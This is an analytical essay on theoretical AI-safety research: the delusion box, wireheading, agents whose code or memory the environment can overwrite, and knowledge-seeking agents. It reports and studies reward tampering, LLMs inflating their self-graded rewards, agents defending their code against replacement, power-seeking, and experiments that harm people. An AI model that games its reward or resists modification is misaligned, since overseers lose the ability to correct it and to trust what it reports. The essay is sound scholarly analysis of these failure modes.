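Changing the utility function alone would not have been enough. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that when all of an agent's hypotheses are deterministic, maximising surprise is the same as maximising information gain, because the agent cannot treat anything as noise.

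Orseau and colleagues show that their agent does not treat noise as information, learns to predict even the consequences of actions it does not take, and avoids actions that lead into inescapable traps. Avoiding traps rules out another kind of self-delusion. Orseau explains to MIRI that an agent that only wanted to predict its future correctly could jump into a trap where it would see the same thing whatever it did. The results hold for any countable class of stochastic environments and any prior over it, and the agent also behaved as expected in toy experiments.

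The reasoning behind Statement 4 also applies to the delusion box, although these results are not about the box. If the agent knows what the box will output, seeing the output doesn't change its beliefs, so the information gain is 0. The gain is also 0 if the box outputs pure noise. A narrower form of Orseau's claim therefore holds. An agent cannot fake information gain through its inputs as long as it updates its beliefs correctly and nothing can alter those beliefs directly.

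Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. Hibbard objects that its utility and horizon functions are very specialised. People will want agents that do other things, and these agents also need protection from self-delusion.

### Utility defined on a model of the world

Hibbard instead proposes computing utility in two steps. The agent first learns a model of its environment from its past actions and observations, then scores the state of the world according to that model. He compares this to judging whether his dogs are happy when they are out of sight. He relies on what he believes about the dogs, and blocking his view of them would not make him believe they were happier.

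One of his two worked examples has a switch in the environment that keeps its position for four steps and then takes a random one. At each step the agent guesses the next position and scores 1 if it is right. If it watches the switch, it can guess correctly on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the fourth, for an average of 0.875. The agent can also overwrite what it sees, but doing so permanently would make it lose track of the switch and lower its average to 0.5, so it leaves its observations unchanged.

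A small change to the utility function would reverse this choice. If the agent scored 1 when its guess matched its observation, it could overwrite each observation with its latest guess and score 1 every time.

In the other example, the agent has to infer a hidden variable from two visible ones, and at each step the usual pattern has a 1% chance of breaking. Hibbard proves that an agent with the correct model will not overwrite its observations, because it would then be less certain of the hidden variable and so earn less. He argues, but does not prove, that the agent is very likely to learn the correct model during training.

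Without the 1% chance, the agent would have no reason to keep observing the world. Hibbard acknowledges that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model can work out the world's state without further observations. Using the delusion box therefore neither helps nor harms such an agent.

Hibbard's approach also requires the designers to describe what they value before the agent has learned its model. For example, a utility function might equal 1 when a person named John Smith is healthy. The agent must find something in its model that corresponds to John Smith and to his health, and it may find nothing or several candidates. Hibbard therefore does not expect the approach to work in arbitrary environments, though he thinks it should work in the physical world, about which designers can make reasonable assumptions. He also says that his two examples are not a proof for a broad class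 of agents.

The model must be accurate as well. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts this but replies that agents with inaccurate models will have simpler and more serious failures, like a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. This is a fair point about gross errors, but it is less reassuring about a mostly accurate model that is wrong about whether the agent's sensors still work.

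In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) agree that an agent which values states of the world avoids wireheading, but they consider its utility function hard to specify, especially for a vague goal such as making people happy. If the agent's model is a neural network, its designers may not know which parts of it represent the things they care about. In Everitt and Hutter's formal model, the state of the world also includes the condition of the agent's sensors, so a badly chosen utility function could assign a high value to states in which the sensors are broken.

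They propose that the agent use rewards as evidence about an unknown utility function. They show that this alone does not help, because such an agent values each action exactly as a reward-seeking agent does. They therefore add a constraint that the agent may take an action only if two predictions of the reward agree in every state that might result. The first is the reward the agent expects to receive, and the second is the reward it would expect from its current beliefs about the utility function.

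For example, a chess program might receive a reward of −1, 0 or 1 without yet knowing which positions are wins. Its beliefs about the utility function assign a probability of 1/3 to a reward of 1 in any position. If it rewires its sensor to report 1, it expects a reward of 1 with certainty. The two predictions differ, so the constraint forbids the rewiring, although nobody told the program which actions count as tampering. Everitt and Hutter prove that under this constraint the agent's value function depends only on the state of the world and the agent's beliefs about what is valuable, not on the reward. Their proof covers a single action and a single reward, and they leave open how to construct beliefs that reliably satisfy the theorem's conditions.

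An agent might also interfere with its model directly. In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) imagine a cleaning robot that receives more reward the tidier it believes the room is. If the robot can edit the memory that stores this belief, it could write there that the room is spotless. It could also replace the routine that updates its beliefs, so that every observation becomes evidence of tidiness. Majha and colleagues say it is unclear whether a robot that updates its beliefs correctly would have a reason to do this.

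Whether the robot is tempted to edit its memory depends on which beliefs it uses to evaluate the future. If it judges a plan by what it will believe afterwards, it has the same motive as the hedonistic agent that sets its utility to 1. Hibbard's agent instead evaluates a plan with its current model, and it includes its own actions in the history from which it infers the state of the world. It can therefore predict that editing its memory would leave the room dirty, but it is safe from the temptation only if it correctly represents that action as a change to its memory.

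### Experiments

Majha and colleagues tested some of these predictions with AIXIjs, a simulator that includes a computable approximation of AIXI. The agent moved around square grids between 7 and 20 tiles wide. It paid a small penalty for each move and a larger one for hitting a wall, and it received a high reward, with a fixed probability, for stepping on a dispenser. It knew the map from the start, except for the dispenser's location. The grid also contained a blue tile that tampered with the agent, in one of four ways:

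- It replaced the reward signal with the largest number available.
- It replaced the reward function, so that every state gave the maximum reward.
- It replaced all later observations with images of dispensers.
- It replaced the function that produces observations, so that every location looked like a dispenser.

The first version was already part of AIXIjs, and Majha and colleagues added the other three. The agent used the blue tile to tamper in all four. Limited computing power sometimes made it miss the opportunity, but it tampered consistently when it planned far enough ahead.

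The experiments are demonstrations more than measurements, and the paper reports no success rates. The reward in the first version was about 10¹⁶, so large that almost any reward-maximising planner that knew about the tile would go there. The agent also knew the map, which removed most of the difficulty of discovering a delusion box, and the premise of Statement 1 is weakest on that discovery. Majha and colleagues did not test an agent that could edit its beliefs.

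Africa and Ting tested a learned version of the same problem by training two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on arithmetic, classifying film reviews and summarising news articles. In one condition, each model graded its own answer, and the grade was its reward. In another, it graded itself in response to the same prompt, but its reward came from an external measure of accuracy. Comparing the two conditions separates the effect of controlling the reward from ordinary overconfidence.

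When the grade was the reward, the average grade that models gave their own summaries exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the grade had no effect on the reward, the gap was still about 0.55, so a large part of the inflation was overconfidence. Llama's summaries had an accuracy of about 0.05 when it controlled its reward and about 0.20 when it received external rewards and gave no grades. On film reviews, the gap for self-rewarded models was only about 0.20. On arithmetic, Mistral inflated its grades but still answered 75% of the problems correctly, so a model can learn to manipulate its reward without abandoning the task.

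Africa and Ting suggest that inflation was worst on summaries because honest work on an ambiguous task promises less reward. This fits the direction of Statement 1, in which a lower average reward r̄ lowers the threshold for using the box. But Ring and Orseau's agents plan to use the box because they foresee what it will do, while training in this experiment reinforced answers that came with high grades, and the models did not need to understand why. The models were also small and had an obvious way to control their reward. Africa and Ting warn that more capable models might inflate their grades even when the grades do not affect their reward, for example to influence whether people deploy them.

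## Survival when the environment can overwrite the code

A reward-seeking agent can fake its rewards forever without risk if its environment can't change its code. Ring and Orseau remove this protection in the second half of *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* by letting the environment write to the agent's code as well as read it. Real software faces this danger too, and Orseau told MIRI that future artificial general intelligences will probably face a gigantic number of attempts to crack and modify them.

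### The fully modifiable agent

At each step, a fully modifiable agent outputs three things, ⟨d, aᵉ, c′⟩. The program d goes to the delusion box, which applies it to the agent's observations before the agent receives them. The inner environment receives the ordinary action aᵉ and c′, the code the agent proposes to run next. It returns ⟨o″, c⟩, where o″ is an observation and c is the code that will run next. This code may be c′ or a different program, such as the simpleton. The external oracle then runs c on the history to produce the next action.

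The agent starts with the code c₀, which follows the corrected planning rule for agents whose code can change:

(4) c₀(h) = argmaxₐ vₜ(h, a), where

vₜ(h, a) = Σₒ ρ(o | ha) · [w(t, |h′|) · u(h′) + vₜ(h′, c(h′))], with o = ⟨o″, c⟩ and h′ = hao

Each possible observation includes a program c, so the sum covers every program that the environment might install.

Suppose an action brings a reward of 1, and the environment then returns the original code with probability 0.9 and the simpleton with probability 0.1. If the original code would then collect a total reward of 9 and the simpleton would collect nothing, the action is worth 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9.1. When the environment ignores the code the agent proposes, the agent can reduce the 10% risk only through aᵉ, by acting on whatever in the world threatens its code.

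### The survival agent

Ring and Orseau describe how the four agents respond to this danger by comparing them with a fifth, the survival agent. Its utility is 1 at each step where the environment returns the agent's original code (cₜ = c₀), and 0 otherwise. It has the same horizon function as the reward-seeking agent. It therefore maximises the expected number of steps, within its horizon, at which it still has its original code.

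The condition requires an exact match, so a faster version of the same program scores 0, as does a copy that differs in a single comment. The survival agent would never permanently adopt an improvement, but it would give up its code for one step if this saved the code for five later steps.

Designers can easily use reinforcement learning to build an agent that tries to survive. *On Reward Function for Survival* (2016) analyzes the decision processes that researchers commonly use to model autonomous agents, and reduces the problem of survival to reinforcement learning with a specific reward function. Ring and Orseau argue that, conversely, an agent that pursues reward ends up trying only to survive, whatever its designers meant to reward.

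A survival agent benefits from learning about threats only if it can do so safely. Statement 5 is that the agent will stop exploring in some environments. The argument uses an environment that leaves the agent's code intact after action 1, but deletes it for one step after action 0 and then restores it. The deletion works like a negative reward, and once the agent considers this environment likely enough, it never tries action 0 again. Ring and Orseau do not write out a proof, but refer to the technique Orseau used to show the same for AIXI.

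The agent may be wrong to avoid action 0. Suppose it counts survival over ten steps and gives 99% probability to the environment just described. It gives the other 1% to an environment in which action 0 has become harmless and the agent must take it once to prevent a permanent deletion after five steps. Avoiding action 0 gives an expected 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 5 = 9.95 steps of survival, and trying it gives 0.99 × 9 + 0.01 × 10 = 9.01. The agent would try action 0 only if it thought the second environment more than 1/6 likely. Action 1 gives identical results in both environments for five steps, so an agent that avoids action 0 can't learn which environment it is in until it is too late to prevent the deletion.

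### When seeking reward amounts to survival

Statement 6 is that, under certain conditions, the informed reward-seeking agent is equivalent to the informed survival agent. The argument needs five premises:

1. The environment can install only two programs, the agent's original code and the simpleton.
2. The delusion box can supply a reward of 1 at every step while the agent still receives true information about the world.
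3. The simpleton earns a reward of 0, because its fixed action sets the delusion box to output 0.
4. The agent knows the environment.
5. The reward-seeking agent and the survival agent have the same horizon function.

While its original code is in place, the reward-seeking agent does best by setting the box to a reward of 1. If it receives a reward of 1, its original code must be in place, because the simpleton would have received 0. Reward and survival are therefore equal at every step, and their totals are equal because the horizons match.

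Every optimal plan for the reward-seeking agent is also optimal for the survival agent. The converse can fail, because the survival agent gains nothing from a reward of 1 and so may leave the box alone.

Ring and Orseau define the survival agent by the code that the environment returns at the end of a step, but their argument for Statement 6 uses the code that acted during the step. This mismatch changes the count by only one step for an agent with a long horizon. It matters more for an agent that counts only the next reward, because the agent's current code already determines that reward and the agent has no reason to care what replaces it afterwards.

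With the delusion box, the agent no longer needs its ordinary actions to earn reward. For example, a robot rewarded for keeping a room at 20 °C normally has to heat the room. Once the box supplies the reward, the robot can devote all its ordinary actions to guarding its computer.

### Removing the premises

Suppose a reward-seeking agent counts rewards over ten steps and has set the box to a reward of 1. At the start of each step, before the agent collects the reward, there is a 10% chance that the environment permanently turns the agent into the simpleton. (Ring and Orseau's environments are deterministic programs, but chance does not affect the argument.) The agent expects a total reward of 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹⁰, or about 5.86. If it can reach a shelter where nothing overwrites its code, it expects 10. The survival agent assigns the same two values, and both agents choose the shelter.

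If the replacement program also collects a reward of 1 at each step, the reward-seeking agent expects 10 with or without shelter and is indifferent, while the survival agent still prefers shelter. If the replacement earned 0.5 per step, the reward-seeking agent would expect 7.93 without shelter, so shelter would be worth 2.07 to it instead of 4.14. The argument therefore supports the claim that a reward-seeking agent defends the collection of reward, but not that it defends any particular code.

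Ring and Orseau's simpleton earns 0 because they chose a fixed action that sets the box to output 0. A program that always sets the box to output a reward of 1 would be just as simple. A reward-seeking agent would lose no reward by becoming that program, as long as nothing later replaced it with one that earned less.

With more than two programs available, the agent may prefer to change its program. Suppose it can install a sturdier one that also collects a reward of 1 but faces only a 1% risk per step. Switching is worth about 9.47 to the reward-seeking agent and nothing to the survival agent.

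| What happens over the ten steps | Reward-seeking agent | Survival agent |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its code in a shelter | 10 | 10 |
| Stays exposed; a replacement earns 0 | 5.86 | 5.86 |
| Stays exposed; a replacement earns 1 | 10 | 5.86 |
| Installs a sturdier program | 9.47 | 0 |

Without the delusion box, the agent has to get its reward from the world, and safe places may offer less of it. If the agent can earn 0.8 per step while exposed and 0.4 per step in the shelter, staying exposed is worth 0.8 × 5.86, or about 4.69, and taking shelter is worth 4. The reward-seeking agent therefore stays exposed, while the survival agent takes shelter.

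The box must also be safe to use. It is safe in Ring and Orseau's model because the inner environment has no access to the program the agent gives the box. Suppose instead that the environment could detect faked rewards, and that only agents that faked them faced the 10% risk. If honest work earned a reward of 0.8 per step, it would be worth 8 over ten steps, compared with 5.86 for faking, so the reward-seeking agent would work honestly.

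The two agents can also choose differently because their horizons differ. An agent might have to choose, with no chance to move later, between a cellar that is completely safe for ten steps and then collapses on whoever is inside, and a bunker that has a 1% chance of failing at once but otherwise lasts. A reward-seeking agent that counts ten steps values the cellar at 10 and the bunker at 9.9, so it enters the cellar. A survival agent that counts a hundred steps values the cellar at 10 and the bunker at 99, so it enters the bunker.

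### From the informed agent to the learner

The remaining premise is that the agent knows its environment. Ring and Orseau again assume, without proof, that a learner will converge to the behaviour of an agent that has this knowledge. Later work makes this assumption harder to defend.

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study agents that learn to behave optimally in every computable environment, in the sense that the value of an agent's behaviour converges to the best value available from its current position. They prove that for any event, with probability 1, either the event happens or the agent eventually loses the ability to bring it about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or what they call incapacitated, meaning so restricted that it could not destroy itself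 if it tried.

The proof starts from an agent that tries some sequence of actions a finite number of times and then gives up. There is a computable environment that matches everything the agent has seen so far, but in which one more attempt would bring the highest reward forever. The agent never makes that attempt, so it is not optimal there, which contradicts the guarantee. The agent must therefore keep trying every sequence of actions, including those that might destroy it. If each dangerous attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving a thousand of them is about 0.004%.

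The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment has a value approaching the maximum. A working delusion box in a safe place would violate this assumption, because it would give a reward of 1 forever. But Cohen and colleagues note that the asymptotically optimal agents designed so far try everything whether or not the assumption holds.

A more cautious learner may stop exploring, as AIXI can. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always brings a reward of 0.5. The other brings 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the reward staying at 0 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action at the first step raises the value of the agent's plan from 0.5 to 0.5875. After a failed attempt at step 100, any further attempt is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops trying. Cohen and colleagues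 call this reasonable, given what happens to agents that never stop exploring.

A learning agent can't be assumed to behave like the informed agent, whether it explores thoroughly or cautiously. Exploring enough to be sure of converging means taking risks that no survival agent would take, while a cautious agent may live longer but may never discover the delusion box, the shelter or the threat.

Even convergence in the limit would not show that the learner tries to survive. Cohen and colleagues' guarantee compares the agent with the best it could do from its current position, so an agent in an inescapable trap still meets the guarantee. For example, once the environment has permanently replaced the learner with a simpleton, an informed agent in the same position could do no better.

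Statement 6 therefore applies most plausibly to a learner that already has good evidence about both the box and the threats. The agent does not need to be certain. If it assigns a 50% probability to the exposed position carrying the 10% risk per step and otherwise believes it is safe, staying there is worth 0.5 × 5.86 + 0.5 × 10, or about 7.93, which is still less than a reliable shelter is worth.

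### Delusion and the need to watch for threats

Goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents, unlike the reward-seeking agent, generally blind themselves when they use the delusion box, so they cannot see a threat approaching.

Ring and Orseau describe two likely outcomes for the goal-seeking agent. It may look for a safe state in the inner environment and then use the delusion box for long enough to fake its goal. It could make itself safe by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating. Or it may pursue the goal in the inner environment without using the box, unless this is so dangerous that the box becomes the better option.

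How much effort the agent puts into safety depends on how long it needs to stay deluded. Suppose it faces a 10% risk per step and could spend one step hiding to become safe. The delay halves the value of success, so hiding first is better than faking observations immediately only if the faked sequence takes at least eight steps.

Goal-seeking agents resemble survival agents at most until they reach their goal, after which they have no reason to survive. Ring and Orseau's introduction says that goal-seeking agents come to resemble survival agents, but the body of the paper more cautiously calls their case "less clear".

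For the prediction-seeking agent, Ring and Orseau again assume that only two programs are possible, but the simpleton now passes the inner environment's observations through the box unaltered. In a complex world, these observations cause many prediction errors, so the agent has a reason to avoid becoming the simpleton. Ring and Orseau conclude that the informed prediction-seeking agent will behave similarly to the informed survival agent.

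The conclusion depends on this change because the simpleton from the reward-seeking case makes the box output 0 forever. A constant 0 is perfectly predictable, so a prediction-seeking agent would lose nothing by becoming that simpleton.

A learning agent faces what Ring and Orseau call a "cruel dilemma". To live longer it needs information about the world, but gathering information means making prediction errors. Suppose a blind agent predicts perfectly until the environment overwrites it, which has a 10% chance of happening at each step. If the agent looks at the world on every other step, it avoids all threats but makes an error each time it looks. Over ten steps, staying blind yields 5.86 correct predictions on average and looking yields 5, so the agent stays blind. Over twenty steps, the values are 7.91 and 10, so it looks.

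An informed agent in a deterministic world largely avoids the dilemma, because it can calculate when each threat will arrive without watching for it. So the resemblance to a survival agent is again easier to defend for the informed agent than for the learning one.

### Why the knowledge-seeking agent protects itself

A knowledge-seeking agent also has a reason to protect its code, since a simpleton would not choose informative experiments. But according to Statement 7, the informed knowledge-seeking agent "cannot be reduced to a survival agent". Staying alive is not enough to satisfy it, because the delusion box gives it no unlimited source of utility.

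Ring and Orseau argue for this with a simpler relative, a surprise-seeking agent that receives a utility of 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction. They assume that after a modification it sees only a predictable 0. A surprise then shows that the original code is still in place, but having the original code does not guarantee a surprise. (The paper attaches these two claims to the wrong directions of its logical arrow, but the explanation in words is clear.)

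The survival agent and the surprise-seeking agent choose differently between a sealed room and the open. In the room, nothing can overwrite the agent and nothing surprising happens. In the open, the agent makes a surprising observation at every step but faces the 10% risk of being overwritten. Over ten steps, the survival agent values the room at 10 and the open at 5.86, so it chooses the room. The surprise-seeking agent values the room at 0, so it goes out.

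The knowledge-seeking agent may still take precautions. Suppose it can spend two steps building a shelter from which it can safely observe the world, but it faces the usual risk and learns nothing while building. It builds the shelter because it then expects 0.9² × 8 = 6.48 surprises, compared with 5.86 without one. Ring and Orseau describe the agent as "somewhat more timorous" when it can die.

The actual knowledge-seeking agent's utility depends on the history, which nothing in this model can erase. What the agent has learned therefore still counts if the environment later overwrites its code, and the agent protects its code only to learn more.

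This reason for survival can run out. *AIXIjs* (2017) describes a type of knowledge-seeking agent that is satisfied once its beliefs have converged to the truth and no uncertainty remains. In a simple world, such an agent would eventually have nothing left to learn and no reason to avoid becoming a simpleton. The motive can also fail earlier if the agent's prior assigns some probability to observations stopping. In an example from *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, an agent that seeks unpredictable observations can then choose an action that teaches it nothing.

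### Should general intelligence seek knowledge?

Ring and Orseau cautiously recommend the knowledge-seeking agent because it keeps interacting with the real world and, in their words, "behaves in accordance with its design". *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gives more explicit conditions for the agent to prefer real observations. The programs in the delusion box must be unable to generate all observations at random with equal probability, and the agent must be unable to predict the environment.

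Knowledge has some advantages as a goal. *AIXIjs* points out that, once designers have chosen the possible environments and a prior, knowledge is an objective quantity that does not depend on an arbitrary reward signal. Orseau describes the agent as completely autonomous, needing no teacher. But this autonomy means that nobody can use rewards to direct the agent towards useful work or away from harmful experiments.

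The utility function ignores the welfare of the people or things the agent studies. For example, an agent studying a town's water supply might learn 1 bit of information per day by watching the town, or 20 bits in one day by shutting off the water, after which the residents leave and there is nothing more to learn. Over ten days, the agent would get 10 bits by only watching and 20 by shutting off the water at once. It would get the most, 29 bits, by watching for nine days and shutting off the water on the tenth.

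The agent therefore has a reason to preserve the town while it is still learning from it. In Ring and Orseau's version, the date at which knowledge counts gets later every day, so the agent can keep postponing the shut-off as long as it is still learning by watching. Once it can learn nothing more that way, the residents' welfare gives it no reason to wait.

Elon Musk is more optimistic about curiosity. He proposed making artificial intelligence "maximally curious" because, as Fortune (2023) reported, he thinks a superintelligence would find humanity much more interesting than its absence. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* quotes a version of the argument that compares Earth with Mars. Earth probably has more to learn about than Mars, but the agent in the water example experiments on the town's residents because it finds the town interesting. Curiosity would protect people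 only if the agent could always learn more by leaving them undisturbed than by doing anything else with them or with the resources they use.

Those resources could matter a great deal. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a hypothetical superintelligence that wants the tastiest possible cheesecake and uses up a galaxy trying different kinds. It explores only to find better cheesecake and stops when further improvements become negligible. An agent that values knowledge for its own sake would have no such reason to stop while it had anything left to learn.

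A knowledge-seeking agent might also seek power, since control over more of the world allows more experiments. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) argues that agents can seek power because of an intrinsic drive to explore, and not only to secure rewards. If two regions offer the same short-term reward, an agent with this drive prefers the one with more possible actions and more to discover. The paper warns that such behaviour may conflict with human interests if nothing moderates it. It analyses a different variant of AIXI, so it supports the concern about Ring and Orseau's agent only by analogy.

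The later knowledge-seeking agent of Orseau and colleagues avoids inescapable traps. This protects the agent more than anyone else, because the agent can keep learning elsewhere after a person dies or a forest is lost, even though these losses are irreversible for others.

Cohen and colleagues' theorem is also concerning because it covers any event, not just the agent's destruction. Two learners it applies to, BayesExp and Inq, explore in the same way as Orseau and colleagues' agent. For these learners, any specific harm to the people around them eventually either happens or becomes impossible for them to cause. They pursue reward and explore only some of the time, so the theorem does not directly cover an agent that seeks only knowledge, but such an agent has even less reason to stop exploring.

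Cohen and colleagues propose a safer use for information gain in an agent called Mentee. It maximises expected reward, but when it expects to learn a lot from exploring, it is more likely to let a mentor, who could be a human, choose its actions. They prove that in the limit Mentee performs at least as well as the mentor and the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to 0. Deferring protects people from reckless experiments as long as the mentor avoids them. But Mentee still seeks reward, so if it came to believe that a delusion box would give it a reward of 1, it would have a motive to use the box and defend its access to it, as Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent does.

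## Memory that the environment can alter

All the agents so far have kept a perfect record of their past. The planning rule averages over the programs that fit the history h, so an agent with a false history plans for the wrong world even if its code is intact. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring let the environment write the agent's history but not its code, so any failure comes from the memory alone.

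### How the environment writes the memory

At each step the environment outputs a complete interaction history, which becomes the agent's memory for the next step, so mₜ₊₁ = oₜ. The memory starts empty. An environment that does not tamper with the memory returns it with the latest action and observation added. Other environments may shorten the history, edit it, or replace it with events that never happened. The agent does not consider this possibility and applies the usual planning rule to whatever it remembers.

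Orseau and Ring distinguish several kinds of history:

- A true history contains one action-observation pair for each step so far, and each memory extends the previous one without changing it.
- A counterfeit history is any history that is not true.
- In a policy-consistent history, every recorded action is the one that the agent's policy would have chosen after the recorded observations.
- A watch-consistent history has the right number of entries for the time elapsed, which an agent with a reliable clock could check.

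They count one modification each time a memory fails to extend the one before it.

### Forgeries that an agent could prove

Theorem 1 shows that some histories are provably false. A deterministic agent can recompute what it would have done at each point in its memory, and if a recorded action differs, the record is false.

The earlier example with the actions "stay" and "try" shows what this test can and cannot detect. In that example, an agent that counts two steps tries first, then tries again after a reward of 1 and stays after a 0. Suppose it is in q₂, where trying gives a reward of 1 instead of the 0 it gives in q₁, and has tried three times. If the environment changes only the first reward to 0, the forgery is provable, because the agent would not have tried again after a 0. But the environment can also replace the whole memory with one failed attempt followed by two steps of staying.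 This forged memory passes the test because it matches what the agent would have done in q₁. The agent then stays forever, receiving 0.4 per step when it could receive 1 by trying.

Theorem 2 shows that the environment can forge even a long history of complex behaviour if the agent has no clock. The environment lets the memory grow unaltered for N steps, then deletes the last N/2 entries and changes the final observation that remains. It repeats this forever. The agent chose every action left in memory before it received that final observation, so the change cannot contradict any of them.

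With N = 10 and one extra step for each rewrite, the environment has altered the memory 100 times after 1,100 steps. The memory then holds 500 entries, all policy-consistent. Orseau and Ring add that the environment may learn more about the agent than the agent can detect. An interrogator could use the same method to ask a question, note the answer, erase the exchange and ask something else.

### Forgeries that a clock does not reveal

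An agent with a reliable clock could detect this trick, since 500 entries cannot cover 1,100 steps. Orseau and Ring therefore ask whether an environment can keep altering the agent's memory while always leaving it the right length. They support their answers with arguments but do not present them as theorems.

Statement 1 is that some environment can alter the prediction-seeking agent's memory infinitely often without breaking either kind of consistency. The forger is a computable program, but the agent in general is not, so the forger cannot simulate it directly. However, in a world that always shows 0, or always shows 1, the agent soon predicts perfectly and settles into behaviour that a program can compute. Its actions before it settles form a finite list, which the forger's program can contain. The forger shows the agent 0s until its behaviour in both worlds would have settled, then alternates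 the agent's memory between all 0s and all 1s.

When its memory contains only 0s, the agent predicts another 0, but its next memory ends in a 1. Each new prediction is therefore wrong, even though the record always shows a long history of perfect predictions.

Statement 2 extends this to the reward-seeking agent, which in some environments stops exploring and so also becomes computable. Making it explore more may not help. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines a form of optimality that allows an agent to explore forever, but only with decreasing frequency. Most of the time, such an agent still exploits what it knows, and Orseau and Ring argue that the forgery still works if the environment can predict when the agent will exploit. Encrypting the memory would help only in environments that let the agent write to its memory, and the environment in Statement 1 does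 not.

The knowledge-seeking agent does better, since according to Statement 3 no environment can alter its memory infinitely many times while keeping it both policy-consistent and watch-consistent. Suppose a program could always predict the agent's actions. Then two environments could differ only in how they respond to an action the agent never takes. The agent would never find out which one it was in, which contradicts Orseau's proof that it eventually learns such differences. So no program can always predict its actions. The environment therefore cannot forge a history of the right length, because it would have to fill in what the agent would have done after observations the agent never saw.

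Orseau and Ring point out a gap in this argument. Without predicting anything, an environment might use a mechanical rule, such as swapping all the 0s and 1s, to turn the real history into a false but consistent one. That swap fails because the agent's first action is always the same, but they do not show that every such rule fails. Statement 3 also holds only under the conditions of Orseau's proof, which include a deterministic environment. A similar argument might work for Orseau and colleagues' later agent in stochastic environments, but these papers do not contain one.

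### Why a coin-flipping agent can do better

A perfectly informed agent in the dualist model never needs to act at random. Theorem 3 is that this changes once the environment controls the memory. Its environment works as follows:

1. At steps 1 and 2, it returns the same memory, o₀, with a reward of 0. It notes the action a₂ that the agent takes at step 2, when its memory is o₀.
2. At every later step, it returns o₀ and a reward of 0 if the agent repeats a₂.
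3. If the agent does anything else, it returns a different memory, o₁, and a reward of 1.

A deterministic agent always takes the same action when it has the same memory. It took a₂ when its memory was o₀, so it takes a₂ again, gets the same memory back, and averages 0 forever. If there are two actions, an agent that chooses between them by coin flip avoids a₂ half the time and averages 1/2.

The paper gives the random agent's average reward as 1/|A|, which appears to be wrong for more than two actions. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* repeats the figure. An agent that chooses uniformly among |A| actions repeats a₂ with probability 1/|A|, so it earns an average of 1 − 1/|A|. With four actions, that is 3/4, not 1/4. The printed figure would be right if the environment rewarded only one particular action other than a₂. The theorem still holds, and is stronger with the corrected figure, because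 the random agent's advantage approaches 1 as the number of actions grows instead of shrinking towards 0.

Lattimore and Hutter use a similar method without altering the agent's memory. Given any computable policy, they construct an environment that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent departs from it, so an agent following that policy always gets 0. Their environment has to compute the policy, so the method fails against an incomputable agent such as AIXI. Orseau and Ring's environment only has to observe the agent's action once and then restore the agent's memory, so it also works against incomputable agents.

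The result depends on the agent having no clock outside the environment's control. With such a clock, a deterministic agent could take one action at step 2 and a different one at every later step, and would earn 1 at every step from the third. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan had found the same pattern in 1994, in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*. In their example, two states look identical. In each state, one action gives a reward of R and switches to the other state, while the other action gives −R and leaves the state unchanged. The action that earns R in one state loses R in the other. An agent with no memory that always takes the same action gets R at most once and then loses R at every step. Choosing by coin flip averages 0. Alternating between the actions earns R at every step except possibly the first, but requires keeping track of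 time.

Randomness can help even when nothing in the environment reacts to the agent's choices. The best-known example in Piccione and Rubinstein's study of forgetful decision-makers, *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997), is an absent-minded driver. He should leave the motorway at the second of two identical exits, but at each exit he cannot remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and missing both is worth 1. He gets 0 if he always leaves and 1 if he never does. If he leaves with probability 1/3 at each exit, his expected payoff is 2/3 × 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 2/3 × 1, or about 1.33. According to *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023), a single agent with perfect recall never needs to randomise to get the best expected result.

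Acting at random, however, makes it harder for an agent to detect a forged memory. The test in Theorem 1 works because a deterministic agent could have produced only one sequence of actions in response to given observations. An agent that flips a fair coin could have produced any sequence, so its recorded actions can never reveal a forgery. An agent that takes one action 90% of the time would have some evidence of forgery if its memory showed it nearly always taking the other. Orseau and Ring leave open how an agent with a stochastic policy should check its history.

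### An agent that does not know what time it is

The agents in Statements 1 to 3 assume their memories are accurate. Orseau and Ring also try to define a modification-aware agent, which knows that the environment may have written everything it remembers. It is unsure of its past actions and does not know how many steps have passed. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) explains that game theorists use the term "absentmindedness" for not knowing whether one has been in the same situation before. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) comments that even a notion such as "in the past" becomes dubious for such an agent.

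It is easy to define the best policy from the outside, as the one with the highest expected utility from the first step onwards. The definition does not tell a running agent how to reason from the memory m that it finds itself with. For that, the agent needs to know how likely each environment was to produce m at some unknown time. If the agent takes no actions and only watches, Orseau and Ring propose

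ρ*(m) = Σ_q w_q · (1/Γ) · Σₜ γₜ, where the second sum covers the steps t at which q outputs m

Here w_q is the prior weight of environment q, γₜ is the horizon weight of step t, and Γ is the sum of these horizon weights. An environment counts for more if it produces m more often or earlier. Earlier steps have larger weights because equal weights for infinitely many steps would not have a finite sum.

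Suppose γₜ = 2⁻ᵗ, so Γ = 1, and the agent's memory is 111. One environment outputs 111 at every step, so it produces this memory with a total weight of 1. Another outputs a string of t ones at step t, so it produces 111 only at step 3, with a weight of 1/8. If both environments had the same prior weight, the agent would assign probability 8/9 to its memory never changing.

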